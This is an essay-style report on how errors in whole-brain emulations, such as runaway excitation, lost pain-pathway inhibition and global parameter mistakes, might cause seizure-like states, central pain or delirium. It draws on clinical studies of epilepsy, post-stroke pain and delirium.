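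*Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE* describes a version of the model built in different software, which also went from synchrony to asynchrony when its builders reduced the effect of calcium. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, a 2019 study with the original model, the critical point lies just above a calcium concentration of 1.25 millimolar, the setting at which the model reproduces several features of living cortex. A small error in that setting could therefore push the model into synchrony. This doesn't prove that real brains sit so close to the critical point, because the modellers chose the setting to match a handful of measurements.

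The bursts weren't seizures, though. They came about once a second, which is closer to the slow waves of deep sleep. People woken from deep sleep often report having felt nothing, so an emulation stuck in that state would have failed, but it probably wouldn't be suffering.

### Synchrony added by the computer

Time steps that are too long in a simulation can also create synchrony that the model's equations don't contain, because they make separate signals arrive together. The neurons that receive these signals are then more likely to fire together.

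*Artificial synchrony in discrete-time simulations*, a tutorial for the widely used simulator NEST, demonstrates the effect with 128 excitatory neurons, all connected to each other. It simulates them once with spikes tied to a grid of steps about 0.03 milliseconds long and once with exact spike times. Its measure of synchrony is the variance of the network's average voltage divided by the average variance of the individual voltages, which is 1 if all the voltages rise and fall together and close to 0 if they vary independently. The tutorial recreates a 1998 study by Hansel and colleagues, which found that either finer steps or interpolated spike times reduce the false synchrony.

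*A General and Efficient Method for Incorporating Precise Spike Times* (Hanuschkin, Kunkel and colleagues, 2010) describes how to include exact spike times in a simulation that otherwise advances in fixed steps. Finer steps are the other remedy, but halving the step roughly doubles the computation. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* concerns a machine designed to run neural networks in real time, usually with steps of 1 millisecond. At 0.1 milliseconds, it runs ten times slower than a living brain. Anyone who wants to hold a conversation with an emulation will therefore be tempted to use coarse steps.

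*EvtSNN* compares a fixed-step simulator with one that jumps from spike to spike. Steps of 1 millisecond changed the neurons' firing pattern, but the paper concludes that the error is often small enough to ignore. According to *Statistics of spike trains in conductance-based neural networks*, the false synchrony that fixed steps can cause appears in models without any randomness, and adding noise removes it. Real synapses are noisy, so an emulation that copied their noise should be less vulnerable than one that omitted it, perhaps to make every run come out the same. Time-step error is the easiest cause of runaway activity to rule out, because the builders can shorten the step and see whether the activity changes.

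### What seizures feel like

People seem to feel least during the most dramatic seizures. In a generalised tonic-clonic seizure, abnormal activity involves both halves of the brain. The person loses awareness, stiffens and jerks, then comes round confused and exhausted, usually remembering nothing of the convulsion. In a typical absence seizure, a child stops in mid-sentence, stares for a few seconds and then carries on, often without noticing the gap. Failing to remember a seizure is weak evidence that the person felt nothing, as the midazolam patients show. But people also fail to answer questions or react to their surroundings during both kinds of seizure, and in absence seizures there is no convulsion to prevent them from reacting.

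Hal Blumenfeld, a neurologist at Yale, attributes the loss of awareness to which parts of the brain the abnormal activity affects. Awareness requires the upper brainstem, the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain) and large areas of the frontal and parietal cortex to work together. Generalised seizures disrupt this system directly. Seizures that seem confined to one temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, often abolish awareness too, which puzzled neurologists. Blumenfeld proposes that such a seizure spreads to deep structures that inhibit the brain's arousal centres. The frontal and parietal cortex, which the seizure never reached, then produces slow waves like those of deep sleep. His group tested this in rats and found that cutting the fornix, a nerve tract through which the seizure reaches those deep structures, prevented the slow waves in the cortex.

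If Blumenfeld is right, a partial emulation could lack this protection. Suppose its builders copied the cortex but left out the brainstem and thalamus. The cortex would then be too quiet, and they would have to supply the missing drive artificially. *The Role of Hub Neurons in Modulating Cortical Dynamics* already does something similar with the Blue Brain model, injecting a constant noisy current into every neuron to stand in for the missing neuromodulators and distant connections. A seizure in one temporal lobe could not turn that current off. Whether this cortex could feel anything is uncertain, but if it could, it might stay aware through a seizure that would have made the original person unconscious.

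People stay aware in many focal seizures, which begin in one part of the brain, and what they feel depends on which part. Common sensations are a rising feeling in the stomach, tingling, flashing lights and déjà vu, and many patients find them odd rather than horrible. Strong emotions are rarer. In 1956 the neurologist Denis Williams described 100 people, out of about 2,000 with epilepsy, who felt an emotion as part of the seizure. For 61 of them it was fear, for 21 depression, for 9 pleasure and for 9 some other unpleasant feeling. Ictal fear (fear during a seizure) therefore affected about 3% of his patients. Studies of temporal lobe epilepsy alone usually find it in around one patient in ten. The fear can be extreme and has no object, and doctors sometimes mistake it for a panic attack.

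Pain is rarer still. Young and Blume reported in 1983 that 24 of 858 patients with epilepsy (2.8%) had painful seizures, with pain in the head, the abdomen or one side of the body. Injuries to the pain pathways are a much more important cause of pain that arises in the brain itself, and they can leave people in pain for years.

A few patients feel ecstasy during seizures. Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, described bliss so great that a person might give ten years of life for a few seconds of it. Published reports cover only some dozens of people, so ecstasy is very unlikely to be the typical experience of a faulty emulation, but these cases show that runaway excitation is not always unpleasant.

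### How often does stimulating the cortex hurt?

Patients' seizures start where their brains are damaged, but an emulation could have errors anywhere. Surgical teams have come closer to testing arbitrary places in the brain. Before operating on people with epilepsy, they pass small currents through the brain while the patient is awake and ask what he or she feels.

The Canadian surgeon Wilder Penfield pioneered this kind of brain stimulation and never found a pain centre. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* reviews his results for the insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain. Stimulating 82 points in 36 patients mostly produced nausea, salivation and other feelings of the gut and mouth, or tingling, warmth and movements. The review also reports a much larger 2012 study by Mazzola and colleagues, who analysed 4,160 stimulations through electrodes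 deep in the brains of 164 patients. Only 60 of the stimulations (1.4%) caused pain.

Nearly all the painful points lay in a small area covering the back of the insula and the inner part of the neighbouring parietal operculum. Penfield could barely reach this area because he stimulated the brain's surface. According to *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain*, stimulating the primary sensory cortex, which maps touch across the body, makes people feel tingling and changes in temperature but no pain. Patients described the pain from the insula as burning, stinging, cramping or crushing, and it could cover from 0.5% to 50% of the skin. Stimulating the insula also caused fear and anxiety in some patients. The exact boundaries of the area are still in dispute. *Middle short gyrus of the insula implicated in pain processing*, another group's study of 25 patients, would put pain further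 forward in the insula.

These results are fairly reassuring for an emulation with one small runaway spot, because the spot would probably be somewhere that causes no pain. But an early emulation may have many faults at once. If fifty spots each had a 1.4% chance of causing pain, the chance that at least one did would be about half. This estimate is rough because doctors put electrodes where they suspect epilepsy, not at random, and runaway activity would probably spread further and last much longer than a brief current. Counting only pain also understates the risk of suffering, because fear is more common than pain in seizures.

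### When a seizure does not stop

Some seizures last a long time without convulsions, a condition called non-convulsive status epilepticus. The term covers states from mild slowness to coma, and doctors often need a recording of the brain's electrical activity to recognise them. In 2000 Towne and colleagues made such recordings of 236 comatose patients with no outward signs of a seizure and found that 8% were having one. Those patients probably felt nothing, though they could not report whether they did.

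Other people with the condition walk, talk and answer simple questions. They seem dazed, and afterwards they may remember very little or describe hours that felt like a dream. Some are frightened or agitated. In a few, a focal seizure causes constant tingling, pain or dread for hours or even days while they are fully aware. Seizures in a faulty emulation would be more like these long seizures than ordinary ones, because a simple model would have no mechanism to end them.

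### Is a local runaway worse than a global one?

A global runaway would probably involve less suffering, if the emulation can feel at all. In people, a seizure that takes over both halves of the brain nearly always ends awareness. In a model like Brunel's, neurons near their maximum rate hardly change their firing in response to outside input, so whatever reached the emulation's eyes or skin would barely affect its activity. It is hard to see how such a network could fear something or feel pain in a particular place.

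Someone could reply that agony needs very little detail, and that a brain with every pain neuron firing flat out might feel nothing else. Patients give this idea little support. Generalised seizures also involve the areas that produce pain, and people don't come round from them describing agony. They might have forgotten it, and a convulsing person could hardly show it, so the possibility remains open, but absence seizures, where there is no convulsion to hide a reaction, give no sign of it either. The start of a global runaway may be worse than the rest, since many people feel fear or a strange sensation in the seconds before a focal seizure spreads. (The surge of activity that sometimes occurs near death is a different matter, because it follows a loss of oxygen, not of inhibition.)

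A local runaway could leave most of the brain working well enough to feel the result, and it is more likely than a global one to go unnoticed in testing. An emulation with all its neurons firing 450 times a second would be easy to notice, and the obvious fix is to strengthen inhibition everywhere until the average looks right. That can leave a patch where inhibition is still too weak. Suppose the scan missed 40% of the inhibitory synapses in one tenth of the network and 10% in the rest, or 13% overall. Strengthening all inhibition by 15% brings the average drive back to −0.25. But if each part mostly receives input from itself, the drive is about −0.29 in the healthy part and +0.14 in the weak patch, which would still run away. The emulation would pass a test of its overall activity while a tenth of it was having a seizure.

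Whether it suffered would then depend on where the patch was. In the visual cortex it might cause flashes of light, which would be a nuisance. In the amygdala, a region involved in fear, it could cause terror, and at the back of the insula it could cause burning pain. Most seizures stop within two minutes, but this one could continue until somebody noticed it.

Runaway excitation should be easier to find in an emulation than in a person, because the builders can read the firing rate of every simulated neuron. They should compare these rates region by region, starting with the few places where stimulation is known to cause pain or fear. This check would still catch only extreme cases. When doctors map a patient's brain, they try to keep the current too weak to trigger a seizure, but a weak current can still cause pain in some parts of the insula. A somewhat overactive patch of the emulation's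 insula might also cause pain, and its firing rate might not look unusual.

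## Pain produced by the damaged brain itself

Pain can come from the loss of part of the nervous system as well as from overactivity in it. In 1906 the French neurologists Jules Dejerine and Gustave Roussy presented microscope sections of brains with damage to the thalamus, through which most sensation reaches the cortex. Their paper *Le syndrome thalamique* (1906) described patients who had lost much of the feeling on one side of the body after a stroke but suffered severe pain on that same side. There was nothing wrong with the arms and legs that hurt.

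Neurologists now call this central pain, meaning pain that results from damage to the brain or spinal cord. Strokes, spinal injuries and multiple sclerosis can cause it. It is one of the most worrying clinical analogues for an emulation because it doesn't require an injury elsewhere in the body, so an emulation's lack of a physical body would not rule it out.

### What it feels like and how often it happens

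People with central pain most often describe it as burning. Of 39 people who had it after a stroke, 32 reported burning, 26 tingling and 25 pain set off by cold. Others describe aching or electric shocks. Many also have allodynia, which is pain from something that shouldn't hurt, such as a sleeve brushing against the arm. The pain usually lies within the area where the patient has trouble feeling pinpricks, heat or cold.

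After a spinal injury, people can have burning pain in legs that cannot feel touch. *Assessment of neuropathic pain after spinal cord injury using quantitative pain drawings* covers 20 people with nerve pain after such injuries, nine of whom had lost all sensation and movement in the lowest segments of the cord. The group's average pain rating for the previous week was 5 out of 10, and half had been in pain for 14 years or more.

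Strokes cause central pain in a minority of patients. Andersen and colleagues (1995) followed 207 stroke survivors in Denmark and found that 8% developed it within a year, rising to 18% among those whose stroke had affected sensation. A later meta-analysis of 21 studies with 20,668 patients found a pooled rate of 11%, with an interval from 7% to 18%, but the results varied widely between studies and there were signs of publication bias. *Pharmacotherapies for Central Post-Stroke Pain* cites the largest study, which found a rate of 2.7% at one year among 15,754 patients. In *Prevalence and Clinical Patterns of Central Post-stroke Pain Syndrome*, Gulati, Sara and colleagues (2026) report diagnosing it in 100 of 720 patients (13.9%) in India. The reported rate probably depends on how thoroughly doctors look for the pain.

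The location of the stroke changes the rate far more than these disagreements do. The same meta-analysis put the rate at 52% after strokes in the thalamus and 57% after strokes in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, though both figures come from small groups of patients. Nerve pain is about as common after spinal injury. *The Impact of Activity-Based Interventions on Neuropathic Pain* cites a pooled rate of 53%, and *Long-term outcome and predictors of neurological recovery in cervical spinal cord injury* reports 47% in a cohort with a median age of 64.

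The pain often starts some time after the damage. In the stroke meta-analysis, it began with the stroke itself in 26% of patients, within the first month in 31%, between one month and a year in 41%, and later still in 5%. (The analysts pooled each figure separately, so the total isn't 100%.) The evidence on spinal injury conflicts. *Vitamin D deficiency and neuropathic pain in chronic spinal cord injury* reports that 85 of 96 people with nerve pain developed it more than three months after the injury, whereas nine of the 20 people in the pain-drawing study had it within a month. The type of pain may explain part of the difference. According to *Neuropathic Pain in the Emergency Setting*, pain well below the injury, the kind that most clearly comes from the cord or brain, usually starts later than pain at the level of the injury. It tends to appear within a year but can take five years.

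Any theory of central pain has to explain why the pain is delayed after the injury and why about half the people with damage in the places most likely to cause it don't develop it.

### Losing the pathway for pain and temperature

The spinothalamic tract carries pain and temperature signals from the spinal cord to the thalamus. Touch and the sense of limb position travel mostly by another route. *Contributions of neuroimaging in central poststroke pain*, a 2024 review, reports that patients commonly have poor sensation of pinprick and cold, that their pain is in the areas where sensation is poor, and that brain scans often show damage along the tract. The high rates of this pain after medullary and thalamic strokes are also consistent with tract damage contributing to it, because the tract runs through the side of the medulla and ends in the thalamus.

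So damage to this pathway seems close to necessary for central pain, but it is not sufficient. In 2003 Nanna Finnerup and her colleagues compared people with spinal injuries who had central pain below the injury with those who didn't, and found that the two groups had lost about the same amount of this kind of sensation.

Damage to a pain pathway can cause pain, which is surprising because cutting the pathway should stop it. Surgeons have sometimes cut such pathways to relieve cancer pain, and it works, though some patients develop a new pain months later. Dejerine and Roussy thought the lesion irritated the surviving tissue around it. Modern theories focus on how that tissue behaves after losing its input.

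### Release from the brake of cooling

In 1911 Henry Head and Gordon Holmes proposed that the pain arises because damage to the outer part of the thalamus stops it from inhibiting the inner part. The American neuroscientist A. D. Craig proposed a more specific version, in which fibres that respond to gentle cooling normally suppress the brain's response to a separate set of pain signals that never stop completely. On his account, if a lesion destroys the cooling route but not the pain route, the person feels those signals as burning.

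A crude version of the idea is

P = N − kC

where N is the ongoing activity in the pain pathway, C is the activity in the cooling pathway, k is the strength of the brake and P is what gets through. If P is zero or less, nothing hurts. Pain can therefore begin without any rise in N.

There's good evidence that a brake of this sort exists. Pressing on a nerve blocks its thicker A fibres before its thin C fibres. *Genes, molecules and patients* describes how people then lose touch and the sensation of coolness, and cold objects start to cause a burning feeling. In the thermal grill illusion, a person puts a hand on alternating warm and cool bars, none of which would hurt alone, and often feels an unpleasant heat. *Thermal illusions for thermal displays* gives Craig's explanation, that the warm bars quieten the cooling neurons in the spinal cord, which then stop damping the pain neurons. Craig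 and Catherine Bushnell found a matching imbalance when they recorded from the spinal cords of cats.

*Analgesia in conjunction with normalisation of thermal sensation following deep brain stimulation* provides a more direct link to central pain. It reports on a man who, after a stroke, had severe pain down half his body and could barely feel heat, cold or pinpricks there. Stimulating the grey matter deep in his brainstem relieved the pain, and normal sensation returned with the relief. Within nine months, both the pain and the numbness had come back. Craig's theory predicts that restoring the sense of cold should relieve the pain. But the pain could equally have been suppressing sensation, and one patient can't settle which explanation is right.

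The inference from the grill illusion to chronic pain is weaker. *Strong and aversive cold processing and pain facilitation in fibromyalgia patients* notes that the illusion is often unpleasant without being painful and that its mechanism is still controversial. *Thermal illusions for thermal displays* lists rival explanations, including one in which warm and cold signals add up on the same neurons. *Evidence for Thalamic Involvement in the Thermal Grill Illusion* found activity in the thalamus during the illusion, as Craig would expect, but cautions that similar brain activity doesn't make the illusion and nerve pain equivalent. The 2024 neuroimaging review mentions a study that failed to confirm the theory's direct link in people with syringomyelia, a fluid-filled cavity in the spinal cord that destroys exactly these fibres. I would guess that cooling does restrain pain, and that losing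 this restraint accounts for some of the burning some patients feel but doesn't explain why only some patients get central pain.

### Bursting in the thalamus

A thalamic relay cell can fire in two ways. Usually it sends single spikes that follow its input. If its voltage has been unusually low for a while, it can instead release a rapid volley of spikes, called a burst. This depends on a set of pores in the cell's membrane, the T-type calcium channels, which get ready to open only when the voltage is low. A simplified model published by Smith and colleagues in 2000 describes their readiness h, which runs from 0 to 1, roughly like this:

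dh/dt = (1 − h) / 100 ms, when the voltage is below −60 millivolts

dh/dt = −h / 20 ms, when it is above

After a tenth of a second at low voltage the channels are 63% ready, and a small rise in voltage can then set off a burst. A cell that has lost its excitatory input from the spinal cord would sit at a low voltage most of the time, so it would be ready to burst most of the time.

*Human Thalamic Somatosensory Nucleus (Ventral Caudal, Vc) as a Locus for Stimulation* reviews recordings that surgeons made in patients with severed spinal cords. Thalamic cells that had served the now numb parts of the body fired in bursts the most. Between bursts they fired the least, as expected if losing input had lowered their voltage. Bursting was most common in and just behind the thalamus's main touch area, and electrical stimulation just behind that area causes pain more often than stimulation within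 it.

But thalamic cells also burst during sleep and drowsiness, which don't hurt. *Thalamic Bursts Down-regulate Cortical Theta and Nociceptive Behavior* (LeBlanc, Cross and colleagues, 2017) reports that when the researchers used light to make thalamic cells burst in living animals, the animals reacted less, not more, to touch that would otherwise have hurt them. The paper suggests that bursting is how the brain adapts to pain. *Involvement of the Cav3.2 T-type calcium channel in thalamic neuron discharge patterns* (Liao, Tsai and colleagues, 2011) reports that in mice lacking one of the T-type channels, inhibitory cells in the thalamus burst less and fewer of them responded to painful stimuli. It is hard to say which of these changes matters.

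A related proposal is that bursting locks the thalamus and cortex into a slow rhythm, and that this rhythm is the pain. *Brain Imaging Biomarkers for Chronic Pain* notes that the same rhythm occurs in people with tinnitus and depression. On present evidence, bursting seems to be a sign that a thalamic cell has lost its input. Neither the presence nor the absence of bursts in an emulation's thalamus would prove whether it is in pain.

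### Slow sensitisation

The last theory offers an explanation for the delay. Neurons that lose input tend to become more excitable, which is called homeostatic plasticity. Pain pathways can also become sensitised, so that each signal produces a larger response than before. *Spinal cord stimulation* describes how glia contribute by causing inflammation, and cites experiments on rats in which chemical signs of inflammation were still raised eight weeks after a spinal injury. A pathway that has lost most of its input could therefore respond to a faint or random signal as if it were strong.

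Sensitisation explains the delay of weeks or months before the pain starts better than the other theories do, and it also explains allodynia. It doesn't easily explain why post-stroke pain starts immediately in a quarter of the patients who develop it. Nor does it easily explain the man whose pain and numbness lifted under stimulation, since rewiring that built up over months shouldn't vanish so quickly, unless the stimulation only masked it. There may well be two conditions, a fast one that depends on lost inhibition and a slow one that depends on sensitisation. Nobody has shown this, but it would explain why no single theory fits every patient.

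### Why the same damage leaves many people without pain

Guédon, Thiebaut and colleagues (2019), in *Dejerine-Roussy syndrome*, used Dejerine and Roussy's 1906 images to match two of the brains to a modern atlas. The patient known as Jos had been in pain, and the patient known as Hud had not. Both had damage to the main relay for body sensation and to the front of the pulvinar, a neighbouring part of the thalamus that recent studies have linked to central pain. The damage also extended inward in Jos and downward in Hud. Guédon and colleagues conclude that damage to the front of the pulvinar doesn't guarantee pain.

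Two lesions can look the same on a scan but spare different fibres. This matters under the disinhibition theory because a stroke that destroys both the cooling route and the pain route should hurt less than one that destroys only the cooling route. People also differ before their strokes in how strongly their brains inhibit pain, and perhaps in how readily their neurons adapt. *Early evoked pain or dysesthesia is a predictor of central poststroke pain* (Klit, Hansen and colleagues, 2014) reports that patients who felt pain or unpleasant sensations when examined soon after a stroke were more likely to develop central pain later. Something in their brains has apparently gone differently well before the lasting pain begins.

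Half of people with thalamic strokes get central pain because people and strokes vary. Copies of one faulty scan hardly vary, so if the scan has an error that causes pain, a thousand copies would probably be a thousand people in pain rather than five hundred.

### The matching errors in an emulation

| Mechanism | Error that could reproduce it | What else the model needs | Earliest onset in simulated time |
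|---|---|---|---|
| Lost spinothalamic input | No spinal cord, or a tract that ends at a damaged slice | Nothing | Immediate, but probably only numbness |
| Release from cooling | A mistraced cooling pathway, or lost inhibitory cells in the thalamus | Ongoing activity in the pain pathway | Under a second |
| Thalamic bursting | Missing input, or too low a resting voltage | T-type calcium channels | About a tenth of a second |
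| Sensitisation | Any lasting loss of input | Simulated plasticity, perhaps glia | Days to months |

Of the possible errors, leaving out the spinal cord is the one early builders are most likely to make on purpose, because scanning a head is already hard and the definition of a whole-brain model doesn't require a cord. An emulation with no input at all from below the neck would feel numb, if it felt anything, because N and C would both be zero and there would be no activity for a loss of inhibition to release. Inhibiting a silent cell had no effect in the fly model for the same reason.

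But builders will replace the missing spinal cord with artificial signals, since the rest of the brain would otherwise be too quiet, and those signals could cause pain. Suppose the virtual body sends signals for heat and injury, but nobody bothered to simulate mild coolness because the virtual room has no draughts. The pain pathway would then be active and the cooling pathway inactive. According to Craig's theory, this imbalance causes burning pain, which would begin as soon as the program started.

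Mistracing could do the same thing. To take invented values in arbitrary units, if N is 4 and kC is 5, then P is −1 and nothing hurts. A scan that loses 30% of both pathways gives 2.8 − 3.5, or −0.7, which is still painless, but one that loses 30% of the cooling pathway alone gives 4 − 3.5, or +0.5, which is painful. As with runaway excitation, a lopsided error does more harm than an even one. The fibres in both pathways are thin and run close together, so random tracing errors would probably affect them about equally, but errors from a software rule that consistently mislabels one cell type would not.

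*Evidence for Thalamic Involvement in the Thermal Grill Illusion* reports that the thalamus of patients with central pain may be underactive at rest and then overreact when a light touch causes pain, possibly because inhibitory cells have died. In an emulation with this fault, thalamic activity would look normal or slightly low until the emulation was touched.

Whether a simulated neuron can burst depends on how much detail the model includes. The integrate-and-fire neurons in today's fly simulations have no calcium channels, so they can't burst in this way, although modellers can add the channels with an equation like the one above. If bursts turn out to matter for pain, a more realistic emulation would be at greater risk of pain than a crude one.

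Sensitisation needs simulated plasticity. Many brain models keep their connections fixed, and an emulation built that way can't develop this kind of pain, however long it runs. But if the original person had central pain when they died, the scan would copy whatever synaptic changes caused it, and the emulation might be in pain from the start.

Builders could also create something very like sensitisation while thinking of it as calibration. The natural way to correct an underactive region is to strengthen its remaining inputs until its firing rate looks normal. Suppose thalamic cells have lost the 60% of their drive that came from the spinal cord. To restore the total, the builders would have to amplify every surviving signal to 2.5 times its proper strength (1/0.4). Homeostatic plasticity might take weeks to do this in a patient, but an engineer could do it in an afternoon, even in a network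 whose connections never change on their own.

Where the model does include plasticity, the length of the run matters for safety. Tests that last a few simulated seconds or hours would miss nearly all the cases in which pain develops slowly. On a machine that runs ten times slower than real time, as SpiNNaker does with fine time steps, a simulated month takes ten months, and perhaps nobody will ever run one. On a machine a hundred times faster than real time, a ten-hour overnight run would cover about six weeks, which is long enough for many patients' pain to begin. An emulation that was comfortable in the evening could have been in pain for weeks of simulated time by the morning.

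Emulating only the cortex wouldn't remove the risk entirely. In the stroke meta-analysis, about 9% of people with central pain had strokes in the cortex, and stimulating the back of the insula can cause pain directly. Whether such pain would be unpleasant depends on which other areas are intact, because some lesions leave people able to feel pain without minding it.

### Could anyone tell?

Patients with central pain can say that they hurt, but for an emulation that can't speak, the best hope would be to detect the pain in its activity. There has been some progress on this in people. For *First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers* (2023), Shirvalkar, Prosky and colleagues implanted electrodes in four people whose nerve pain no treatment had relieved. Three had pain after a stroke and one had phantom limb pain, according to UCSF's *Has Science Cracked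 the Code on Chronic Pain?* (2023). The electrodes recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex, long associated with the unpleasantness of pain, and the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. At home, the patients rated their pain several times a day for 78 to 184 days, making a brain recording each time.

The team then trained a program for each patient to tell high-pain recordings from low-pain ones, using the strength of brain rhythms in different frequency bands. Given one recording of each kind, the best programs ranked the high-pain one higher 67%, 85%, 72% and 80% of the time in the four patients, where guessing would give 50%. The signal also lasted over time, as programs trained on the first 70% of a patient's data generally did even better on the remaining 30%. Predicting the exact pain score on the 0 to 10 scale mostly failed.

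That is impressive for a measurement from a few electrodes, but it is some way from a pain detector. The patients' average rating was 7.8 out of 10, and "low" only meant below that patient's own median, so the programs learned to distinguish bad pain from worse pain, with no pain-free recordings from the same person. The informative rhythms also differed from patient to patient, although the orbitofrontal cortex on the side opposite the pain was informative in all four.

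Shirvalkar and colleagues also applied a hot probe to the patients' skin. They could predict ratings of this brief pain in only two patients, and only with data from the cingulate cortex. A program trained on chronic pain predicted the heat ratings in just one. Researchers could therefore easily miss chronic pain in an emulation if they recorded what its brain does when something hurts its virtual hand, then searched for the same pattern while it rests. Checking the insula for unusual firing rates should catch some seizures but might also miss chronic pain, if the thalamus of a patient in constant pain can be underactive at rest.

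A follow-up preprint from 2025, *Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain*, adds some evidence that the signals are useful. Doctors stimulated different parts of six patients' brains during a ten-day hospital stay to see what helped. Five patients had meaningful relief and received permanent implants that switched stimulation on when their own brain signals indicated pain. In a blinded comparison, this worked better than sham stimulation, and the benefit lasted for up to three and a half years. Pain News Network's *Experimental Brain Implant Gives Long-Term Relief from Chronic Pain* noted that the study had not yet been peer reviewed. The sample is tiny, and relief doesn't prove that the signals are the pain itself, since they could reflect low mood or poor sleep that comes and goes with the pain.

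Each of these detectors also needed months of one person's own pain ratings. If someone already had chronic pain, researchers could collect those ratings before the scan, then run the trained detector on the emulation's simulated brain rhythms. If the person had never had chronic pain, there would be no ratings to train a detector on, so none of this kind would be ready if a scanning error gave their emulation central pain.

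## Delirium and other disturbances of the whole brain

Some settings in a brain model apply to every neuron. One may scale the strength of all the synapses, another may set the concentration of salts around the cells, and another may convert room-temperature measurements to body temperature. If one of these is slightly off, every neuron works a little wrongly, even though no pathway is missing and no patch has runaway activity.

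The temperature setting shows how easily this could happen. Biologists often study ion channels, the pores that carry a neuron's electrical currents, in cells at about 22 °C, where the channels open and close more slowly than in a living brain. Modellers correct for this with Q10, the factor by which a process speeds up when it gets 10 degrees warmer. For a difference of 15 degrees,

speed at 37 °C = speed at 22 °C × Q10^1.5

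Values of 2 and 3 are both common. If the true value is 3 and the builders enter 2, they speed the channels up 2.8 times instead of 5.2 times. Every channel is then 46% too slow, as it would be in a person whose brain had cooled to about 31.5 °C. People that cold are usually confused or drowsy.

The best clinical analogue for an error like this is delirium, a state of confusion that develops over hours or days, disturbs attention and awareness, and tends to fluctuate during the day. Infections, operations, drugs, organ failure and abnormal blood salts can all cause it. People with hyperactive delirium are restless, talkative and often agitated, while those with hypoactive delirium are slow, quiet and drowsy. Many patients switch between the two. *Phenomenological and Neuropsychological Profile Across Motor Variants of Delirium* suggests that these causes produce similar symptoms because they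 share a final common pathway in the brain. If so, a wrong constant in an emulation's program might also produce these symptoms.

### What goes wrong in a delirious brain

The oldest theory is that delirium comes from a shortage of acetylcholine combined with an excess of dopamine. Acetylcholine reaches nearly the whole cortex and helps people pay attention and form memories. Drugs that block it, such as scopolamine, can make a healthy person delirious. *From Bench to Bedside*, a review of delirium after surgery (Meza Monge, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), reports that acetylcholine in the fluid around the brain falls by 35–50%, and that the breakdown products of dopamine rise by 40–70% in hyperactive patients. These figures are rough, but their direction fits the theory.

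Treatments based on the theory have mostly disappointed. Rivastigmine slows the breakdown of acetylcholine, so it should help if the theory is right. In a trial that Meza Monge and colleagues describe, it didn't shorten delirium, and more patients died with the drug than without it, so the researchers stopped the trial early. Antipsychotics block dopamine, but guidelines don't consistently recommend them for preventing delirium. Perhaps the imbalance is only one of several problems, or perhaps a drug that spreads through the whole body can't restore the timing of a chemical signal.

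*Investigating how electroencephalogram measures associate with delirium* (Boord, Moezzi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 31 studies that recorded the brain's electrical rhythms with electrodes on the scalp. Delirious older adults generally had more slow waves and less of the faster alpha rhythm, which is typical of relaxed wakefulness. Activity in different regions of their brains was also less coordinated. One common measure of this coordination is the phase lag index, which is 0 if neither of two signals consistently runs ahead of the other and 1 if the same one always does. *Electroencephalogram Features of Perioperative Neurocognitive Disorders in Elderly Patients* reports that, among 49 heart surgery patients, the median index in the alpha rhythm was 0.120 in the delirious patients and 0.140 in the others.

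That is a drop of only 14%, and the two groups overlapped. Small studies of children waking from anaesthesia suggest the opposite, with overexcited brains and stronger connections. A builder therefore couldn't rule out delirium by checking that an emulation's rhythms looked roughly normal.

A toy calculation suggests why an error too small to notice in any one neuron could still ruin attention. If each stage of processing passes on 5% less signal than it should and nothing compensates, about 90% of the proper signal is left after two stages and 36% after twenty. A reflex takes few steps, while paying attention probably requires signals to go back and forth between distant regions many times. Having few steps may be one reason Shiu's fly model still predicted feeding well when every synapse was 30% too weak or too strong. Real circuits compensate for lost signal to some extent, so the numbers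 are only an illustration.

### What patients remember

Breitbart, Gibson and Tremblay (2002), in *The delirium experience*, followed 154 hospital patients with cancer and delirium. The delirium cleared completely in 101 of them, and 54 of these recalled the episode when asked. They rated their distress at 3.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. Patients who had held delusions, such as a belief that the nurses meant them harm, were much more likely to be distressed.

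In 2009 Eduardo Bruera's group in Texas reported that 73 of 99 patients with advanced cancer remembered being delirious, and most of them had found it distressing. Grover, Ghosh and Ghormode (2014), in *Experience in Delirium*, used the same questionnaire in a north Indian hospital, at least a day after the delirium had ended. Only 71 of their 203 patients (35%) remembered being confused, but 61 of those 71 had found it distressing. About half of the 61 spoke of fear. Some had seen snakes in the bed and in their food, or people trying to attack them. One had felt insects crawling all over the body. (People who lose their sight can hallucinate too, but they usually think clearly.)

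In the two studies that looked at severity, Breitbart's patients remembered less if their delirium had been more severe, and Grover's remembered more. But most of Breitbart's patients had moderate or severe delirium, whereas about a third of Grover's had less than the full syndrome. Both results would make sense if memories of delirium became more common as it got worse, up to a point, and then rarer. As with the midazolam patients, forgetting wouldn't show that the most severely affected had felt less.

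Some of the worst memories come from intensive care. *Wanting to Forget*, a case report, says that between 25% and 73% of survivors remember delusions or hallucinations. They typically recall staff poisoning them, torturing them or conspiring against them, and the memories can stay vivid for months. Wade, Brewin and Weinman, in *Intrusive memories of hallucinations and delusions after intensive care*, found that 65% of 157 patients had hallucinated, and that 47% already had intrusive memories before they left.

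The lasting harm is less clear, though a good recovery doesn't make the delirium itself less terrifying. Svenningsen, Egerod and colleagues (2015), in *Symptoms of Posttraumatic Stress after Intensive Care Delirium*, interviewed 297 Danish patients by telephone two months after intensive care. Twenty-one had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and 12 of those (57%) had been delirious, close to the 54% in the whole group. Patients who remembered delusions were more anxious. The patients who took part were younger and healthier than those who didn't, so the study probably missed some of the worst cases.

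### Quiet patients suffer too

Breitbart and colleagues found that patients with hypoactive delirium were just as distressed as those with the hyperactive kind. Grover's group thought their own results conflicted with this, but the difference is mainly in how many patients remembered the episode. Only 3 of their 13 hypoactive patients did, compared with 40 of 131 hyperactive patients. All 3 had found it distressing, as had 35 of the 40. Three patients are too few to settle the question, but their reports give no reason to think that hypoactive patients who remember the episode found it less distressing.

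Tests of thinking also give no reason to believe that quiet, hypoactive patients suffer less. In *Phenomenological and Neuropsychological Profile*, hyperactive, mixed and hypoactive palliative-care patients were about equally impaired. Svenningsen and colleagues note that only 9% of positive delirium tests in Danish intensive care came from hyperactive patients, even though many patients there have frightening delusions. A patient who thinks the staff are trying to poison them may well decide to lie still.

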